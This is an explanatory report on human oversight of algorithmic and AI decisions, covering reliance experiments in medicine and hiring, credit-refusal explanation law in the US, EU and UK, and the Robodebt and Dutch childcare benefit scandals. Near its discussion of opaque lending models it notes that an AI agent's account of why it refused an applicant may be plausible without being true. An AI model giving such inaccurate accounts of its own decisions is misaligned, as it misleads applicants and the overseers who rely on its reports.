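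Another experiment shows how combining human and AI judgment can go wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. For each reading, the radiologists had an AI system's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The standard for accuracy was the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI system, an image classifier first published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

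Clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to them. The predictions made the estimates more accurate when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, but less accurate when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In it, a radiologist's final log-odds of disease equal

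b × (the evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × (her own log-odds).

The estimates are 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. If the AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds of disease by ten, the radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26). They gave the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist has already raised her estimate because of a faint shadow, an AI prediction based on the same shadow adds little new information. Counting the shadow twice can lead her to raise a false alarm. A radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it in a particular case.

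### Reviewers with current models

Most of the studies in the 2024 analysis used older prediction systems, so the result might differ for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second result rests on much less evidence than the first. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

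Medicine has some of the best individual trials. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without had 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they consulted it first or as a second opinion, but the physicians did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

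Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomised study added in 2026, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The plans were better with AI but scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the model's.

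Wu and colleagues also found that omissions, such as a test that nobody ordered, made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. This is a problem for any process in which a person approves what the machine proposes, because a reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page but has to think through the case herself to notice a missing test.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians used CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer to each and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

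The same counts show how the physicians would have performed as CORA's reviewers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and they finished with a wrong answer in 67, a false-override rate of about 10%. Although the physicians clearly did better with CORA than without it, they still gave 128 wrong answers on these questions, compared with 92 if they had accepted everything CORA suggested. With that catch rate, their review would have reduced errors only if their false-override rate had been below 4.8%.

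Physicians were more likely to change their answer when they thought a citation supported CORA, whether CORA was right or wrong. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 34% otherwise. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a citation gave support, so a plausible wrong answer might have both persuaded them and made its citations seem more supportive.

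Exam questions also have one right answer and no patient to examine, which favours the machine. In a real clinic, doctors may rely on AI less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers could not tell apart the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have noticed an error.

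### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Reviewers are also supposed to stop a system from discriminating. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had members of the public act as job and loan applicants. The applicants did timed addition and decided how much to repay after a loan had grown into a larger sum. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

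One group had no AI. Another got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made no measurable difference. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The generic system led them to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italians. The fair system removed their preference for women but not their bias over nationality.

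Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals lost much of the benefit of the system's accuracy, yet their choices still reflected some of its discriminatory bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

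A University of Washington experiment presented in October 2025 found much stronger reliance. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 Americans screened candidates for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in those recommendations even when it was moderate. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, puts the rate at 90%. Reliance can evidently range from barely above chance to nearly complete, depending on the task and how the advice is presented, so a bank cannot assume its own reviewers will behave like those in a published study.

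### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this by adding a token reviewer. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines the term precisely.

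He argues that all three approaches require officials to recognise bad recommendations and overrule them for good reasons, which people mostly lack the ability to do. He cites evidence that London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

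Green also argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none because it reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision, although senior officials chose the system and set her workload. Green says agencies should improve or stop using any algorithm that needs frequent correction.

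The newer experiments support a weaker version of Green's first premise, that people are unreliable reviewers but still catch some errors. The physicians using CORA kept their own right answer in 65% of the cases where its advice was wrong, and the bird identifiers improved on a machine that was right 73% of the time. Green himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. How well people review depends on the task, what information they have that the machine lacks, and how accurate the machine is.

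The second premise is about politics and organisations, so these experiments cannot test it. Insurers' use of clinician sign-off fits it well, since companies have pointed to the clinician when critics objected to the software. Establishing the premise more generally would require showing that agencies bought worse systems because a reviewer was in place, or would have bought none without one, which is plausible but hard to prove.

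Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. This would be slow for minor tools. For serious decisions, requiring evidence seems right, because the agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

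### Ways to improve review

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most experiments test untrained or badly supported reviewers. Training may help, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from AI after being taught how to use it. But a briefing is probably not enough. Agarwal's radiologists studied the system's track record, looked at 50 examples and passed a comprehension test, and they still did badly at combining its predictions with their own judgment. Reviewers might learn more from feedback on their own overrides, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained they didn't get.

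Careful review requires more time than the seconds that some insurers' doctors spent on a claim. But more time isn't sufficient, since the radiologists had no time limit and took nearly three minutes per patient.

Any organisation could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by hiding test cases in their work, as an insurer could with its physicians. If a reviewer caught 30 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate would probably be between 22% and 40%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would inflate her score. Planted errors might also keep her alert. If the system errs 1% of the time and she reads 50 files a day, she would otherwise see an error only about once every two days.

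Measuring false overrides requires a larger test. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to review about 1,000 correct machine decisions without wrongly overturning any before her employer could be 95% confident that her false-override rate was below 0.3%. Most organisations would need to pool results from several reviewers.

Selective referral, which sends people only the cases where they are likely to help, has the strongest support. Suppose the system in the first example can identify its 500 least certain decisions, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The same reviewer, with a 30% catch rate and a 2% false-override rate, would correct 18 errors and introduce about 9. Total errors would fall to about 91 instead of rising to 268, and she would read 95% fewer files. If the extra time let her catch 60% of the errors in those files, the total would fall to about 73. Nobody would review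 the decisions containing the other 40 errors, so the organisation would still need to check a random sample of the decisions it didn't refer.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar policy from their radiologists' results. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would decide most of the rest without seeing its prediction. When missing a disease would be very harmful, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and generative AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies they compared differed in other ways that could explain this. In a lending case study, HIIG, a German research institute, concluded that human judgement matters most in ambiguous applications.

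### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put overall accountability ahead of a human in the loop, Alexander reported. Firms had already raised similar doubts in February, when several participants at Bank of England roundtables (2026) said that AI agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the same month record the concern that keeping a human in the loop could become harder as firms adopt agents.

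On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, and signalled that AI might need its own rules (Seers 2026, Reuters). In a 2024 speech, she had asked where, and to what degree, a human in the loop should be required, according to Slaughter and May.

If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, the firm needs more than ten full-time reviewers. By the end of the day, they may be approving payments without reading them.

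Overall accountability gives a firm a reason to find the control that works best, which may be selective referral, a spending limit or a delay before large payments leave the account. But accountability works mostly after the fact. If an AI agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer needs someone who can stop or reverse the payment that day, regardless of who is held responsible later.

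## Refused credit: the reasons owed to the applicant

A bank that refuses a plumber a loan for a van can explain the decision in several ways. It can tell her accurately how it calculated the result, for example that she scored 550 points and needed 600. It can justify the refusal by showing that people with her record often fail to repay and that it is fair to count this against her. Or it can advise her to pay off a credit card and apply again.

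An explanation can correctly state why an applicant was refused without justifying the refusal or telling her what she can change. For example, her score may be lower because many former students of her college default on their loans. That is a weak justification for refusing someone who has always paid on time, and she can't do anything about it.

### Reasons from a points score

Suppose the bank awards points for four factors and lends to anyone who reaches 600. The plumber scored 550, and to find the main reason, the bank has to compare her points on each factor with other people's.

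| Factor | Plumber's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 170 | 175 | 5 | 220 | 50 |
| Debt relative to income | 140 | 150 | 10 | 165 | 25 |
| Steadiness of income | 110 | 145 | 35 | 150 | 40 |
| Years in current work | 130 | 130 | 0 | 125 | −5 |
| Total | 550 | 600 | 50 | 660 | 110 |

The plumber lost the most points on the steadiness of her income when compared with applicants who just passed, but on her payment history when compared with all applicants. Applicants who just pass tend to have some late payments too, so hers hardly set her apart from them.

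American rules allow either comparison, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal rules on consumer lending. If the bank gave two reasons, one method would produce "income and debt" and the other "payment history and income", and both letters would be accurate. The comparison with people who barely passed is more informative about this refusal, because it shows where she fell short of them.

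Neither comparison identifies the best way for her to qualify. Suppose that paying off a £2,000 credit card would raise her points for debt from 140 to 190. She would then have 600 and get the loan, although debt is not the main reason under either method. Getting a steadier income might take her years. Useful advice depends on what she can change and how many points each change would add, and the shortfalls show neither. Advice that raises her score can also be bad for her finances. If she empties her savings to clear the card, she gains 50 points but may be no more likely to repay.

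### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. Collazo (2021), in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, quotes the original rationale that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and that applicants learn where their credit falls short.

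A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB commentary requires the lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to mention it. If the lender relied on a credit agency's score, listing the factors that lowered that score isn't enough.

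However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The plumber's letter could therefore lawfully cite her income without saying whether it was too low or too irregular. The rule gives applicants a true account of the computation, but one that lacks detail and has little of the educational value described in Collazo's quotation.

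The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. One, from 2022, dealt with refusals by complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from its sample checklist when none of them was accurate or specific. It withdrew both in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The circulars only interpreted the duty, so a lender that uses AI must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it has less official help in working out what that means for a model with hundreds of inputs.

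### Earnest's drop-down menu

The student lender Earnest shows how a firm can send applicants false reasons without anyone intending to deceive them. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change its practices, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The settlement, the Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the allegations in detail. Earnest denies them.

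When Earnest's staff refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, staff chose another one. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a reason, the application went to an employee, who had to guess why the lending model had refused it because they could not see how it had reached its result.

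The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also objected to a factor in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, the model used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which the office alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An accurate letter could have disclosed this factor, but it would not have resolved the objection, which was to Earnest using the factor at all.

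Human judgement had not made the process fairer. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the models with no written policy on when to do so, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. According to the office, Earnest then built another model at least partly to replicate the underwriters' decisions.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using college rank and college default rates, test its models for discrimination every year, and be able to validate every reason on every letter. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses "interpretable models", a term the settlement does not define.

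### Discrimination without intent

Part of the case against Earnest relied on disparate impact. *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (Casey, 2026) describes this as policies that appear neutral but tend to harm certain groups disproportionately. For decades, the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised such claims unless the lender could justify the practice.

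The CFPB reversed this position in a rule of 22 April 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Before the rule took effect on 21 July, the bureau had told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

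This change probably matters more for models than for loan officers, because a model has no intentions and its developers seldom write down a wish to exclude anyone. The Santander researchers' penalty for applicants with thin credit files would be hard to challenge as intentional discrimination, even though it gives equally creditworthy people different chances of a loan. Federal supervisors no longer ask lenders to justify a neutral factor that disadvantages one group more than others, but lenders still may not deliberately score people by race or sex, and states can enforce their own laws.

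Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing groups and others filed the first in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and the last briefs are due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. The plaintiffs say ECOA permits disparate-impact claims. According to the blog, the statute lacks the wording that usually supports such claims, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

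The CFPB kept the duty to give reasons, but in a separate rule in May it dropped a requirement for lenders to report why they refuse small businesses. An American plumber can still learn why a lender turned her down, but regulators will find it harder to compare the reasons she was given with those given to thousands of other applicants.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

European law begins with a more basic matter, whether a machine may make the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may automate such a decision only if one of these exceptions applies:

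- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person explicitly consents.

If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her side of the case, contest the decision and have a human step in. Firms may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only in narrow circumstances.

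A credit agency can try to avoid all this by leaving the final decision to the bank. SCHUFA, a German agency, tried this in the case that became *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

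The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower reading, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, whether a refusal is automated depends on what determines it, not on who signs it. On this reasoning, the decision is still automated when a bank employee rejects every applicant with a low score.

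Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as one because the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU set no threshold for the refusal rate. A bank that lends to a third of applicants with low scores would have a good argument that it makes its own decisions, while one that lends to 1% would not. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that staff simply follow the score, but banks that want to rely on human judgement will need records of what their staff considered besides the score.

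Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court doubted that national law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

### Dun & Bradstreet: how much of the logic

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian customer, known as CK, invoked this right after a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

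The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which did little to explain the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that she was entitled to more information. The company gave her none, and the dispute reached the CJEU as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An expert appointed by a Viennese court had proposed that CK receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The company would also give her the scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

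In February 2025 the CJEU ruled instead that a firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because few people could understand either. A firm also can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how its real assessment had differed from the flattering one it showed CK.

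The court suggested that it could be enough to tell an applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The plumber's bank might write that she would have passed with £2,000 less debt. This is close to the advice she needs and goes well beyond what American lenders must disclose. It is also easier to test than a list of factors, because someone can enter the new figure into the model and see whether she passes.

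Many statements about what would have changed a refusal are true at once, and the lender can choose which to give the applicant. "You would have passed with ten more years in business" may be accurate but useless to the applicant. Such statements also don't show that the lender was right to use the factor they mention.

The court held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

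This arrangement divides accountability sensibly. The applicant gets an explanation she can follow, and an official can examine the formula to check whether the explanation is true. But it works only if the applicant is persistent. More than five years after first winning the argument, CK was still in court over a phone contract worth €120 a year.

### Britain's looser rule and the EU's AI Act

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Since February 2026, firms no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions and can rely on almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

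Firms must still tell people about significant automated decisions, and let them respond, contest the result and have a human intervene. A decision is exempt only if a person was meaningfully involved in it, and the Act requires firms judging this to consider how far profiling produced the result. That makes it harder to claim that someone who approves a score without scrutiny has made the decision. British courts may take the two European rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

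For the plumber, the change is smaller than it sounds. Her bank could already argue that an automated check was necessary for a loan contract, and her main protection before and after the Act is the right to a human review. The experiments on human oversight give her reason to worry about the quality of that review. She also loses the general presumption against automating such decisions, which could matter more where firms had no contract to rely on.

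The EU has instead added rules through its AI Act, which classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must design these high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice automation bias, and override or stop them. A bank that uses one must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The bank must also assess the system's effects on applicants' fundamental rights before first using it, and must tell applicants that it uses the system.

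The Act gives someone who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask the bank for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. If an underwriter really weighs the score against other evidence, the SCHUFA ruling would not apply, but the bank would still owe an explanation under the AI Act. Where other EU law already provides such a right, that law applies instead.

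Under the 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk duties, those for credit scoring apply from December 2027.

### Simple models or explanations afterwards

The surest way to give accurate reasons is to use a model that people can read. With the four-factor score, the bank can show where the plumber lost her points, and a validator or a court can check the calculation by hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. She also disputed the claim that simpler models are much less accurate. In a 2018 competition on credit data, her team's transparent model performed about as well as opaque alternatives.

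Lenders who prefer complex models reply that methods for explaining these models are good enough. A popular method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It adds the applicant's factors to a baseline in every possible order and averages how much each factor changes the score. For a simple points score, the result equals the shortfall in the table above, so the lender still has to choose whom to compare her with.

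The method can mislead when a model's factors interact. Suppose a model would give the plumber 600 points but subtracts 50 if she has both an irregular income and high debts. Whichever factor the method considers second accounts for the whole 50-point loss, so averaging over both orders assigns 25 points to each. If she received those figures in a letter, she could conclude that fixing one problem would raise her score only to 575, when fixing either would raise it to 600.

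The bank could avoid this mistake by running the model again with lower debts and checking whether the result changes. Explanation methods can therefore suffice if the lender picks one that suits the purpose and checks it against the model, as the Earnest settlement requires for every letter. Accuracy also matters to applicants. If a complex model wrongly refuses 80 creditworthy people in every 1,000 and a simple one wrongly refuses 100, a lender using the simple model can explain its refusals clearly but wrongly refuses 20 more people.

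A simple model can still be unfair or misleading. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest penalised applicants for their college's default rate using a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen by hand. The scorecard was easy to read, which may have made the problem easier to find, but Earnest did not test it for disparate impact. A score with only four factors can also conceal a complicated model if one of those factors is a score bought from an agency like SCHUFA.

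A reasonable rule would require lenders to show, before choosing an opaque model, that it is more accurate on their own applicants by enough to matter and that the reasons they send those applicants pass testing.

Few AI agents built on language models could meet that condition today. A lender can ask an agent why it refused someone, but Reed and colleagues warn that its explanation may be plausible without being true. Changing the inputs and rerunning the agent is a more reliable way to find the reason, but the decision may vary even when the inputs stay the same. If an agent refuses the plumber in 60 of 100 identical runs, chance is part of the true reason for her refusal, and lenders will not want to tell her that.

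## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands both used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits, and both demanded repayment from many who owed little or nothing. A government agency that wrongly decides someone owes it money can cut their benefits, keep their tax refund or take money from their bank account, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan leaves them no poorer. Neither system used advanced AI, and the Australian one's calculations were mostly division.

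The Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on it in July 2023. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on how much a recipient earns each fortnight. The tax office only knew how much an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income she had reported.

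Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

The real benefit rules were more complicated, but in this simplified example she got A$500 a fortnight and would lose 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in that fortnight. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this would have created a false debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10% penalty that the department added to many debts. She was entitled to all of the A$6,500 in benefits she received over that period.

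The annual income figure is correct, but it doesn't show when she earned the money. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay all year, but few such people need unemployment benefits. It works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

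Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of her benefit. If her income is averaged, she appears to earn A$100 in each fortnight and loses nothing.

In 2020 the government conceded that about 470,000 of roughly 567,000 averaged debts (83%) were false, according to the University of Wollongong. The debts were unlawful because of how the department had calculated them, but some people did owe money once it used their actual income.

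### Who had to prove what

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with reported income. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide pay details.

Under Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. From September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases it had previously investigated in a year. It told people to explain the mismatch online and deliberately left the responsible team's phone number off the letters, because the planned savings depended on keeping people away from staff.

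Disproving the debt could be very hard. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years, and some employers had since closed. Many former recipients had moved and never got the letter. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging. The Royal Commission found that by late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had an averaged debt.

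Some people got a debt because they replied to the letter, which asked them to confirm how much an employer had paid them in the year. If they confirmed the amount, the department averaged it without having warned them that it would.

### Who knew that it was unlawful

Officials received legal warnings before the scheme began and repeatedly while it ran:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that averaging might conflict with the law.
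- In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it. Within two weeks, the proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.
- In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court decision. He accepted the department's account, and ministers then used his report to defend the scheme.
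- In August 2018, an outside law firm said in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.
- In September 2019, the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached the same conclusion. In November a court ruled against averaging in a case the government had agreed to settle, and the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

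The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison.

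Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted. Witnesses before the commission made important admissions that prosecutors could not use in a criminal court, and the commission thought the remaining evidence was too weak. This is a common trade-off, because an inquiry that can force people to testify may find out what happened but lose the means to punish them for it.

### What Robodebt cost

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

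A first class action ended in 2021 with a further A$112 million for the victims. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen, including evidence about what officials knew. Two victims sought to appeal against the settlement because of these documents. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, and the court approved the deal in June 2026.

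About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the appeal, the average share is at most about A$3,500. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

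The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the unlawful debts, so it appears to treat money the government was never owed as a loss. The settlements alone cost up to A$660 million, although the scheme was meant to save money. Other losses cannot be measured this way. Beach refers to many documented cases in which a person's death was connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement compensates close relatives who became mentally ill as a result of such a death.

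### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents pay for childcare and get much of the cost back from the state as a benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on estimates of income and hours of care, so later corrections are normal. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for extra checks.

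One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Low income also raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, treated the handling of dual nationality data as a separate violation, although press reports often name dual nationality as the risk factor. The tax authority had unlawfully kept old records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It had also used nationality in its searches for organised fraud.

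The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications made in 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face extra scrutiny (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

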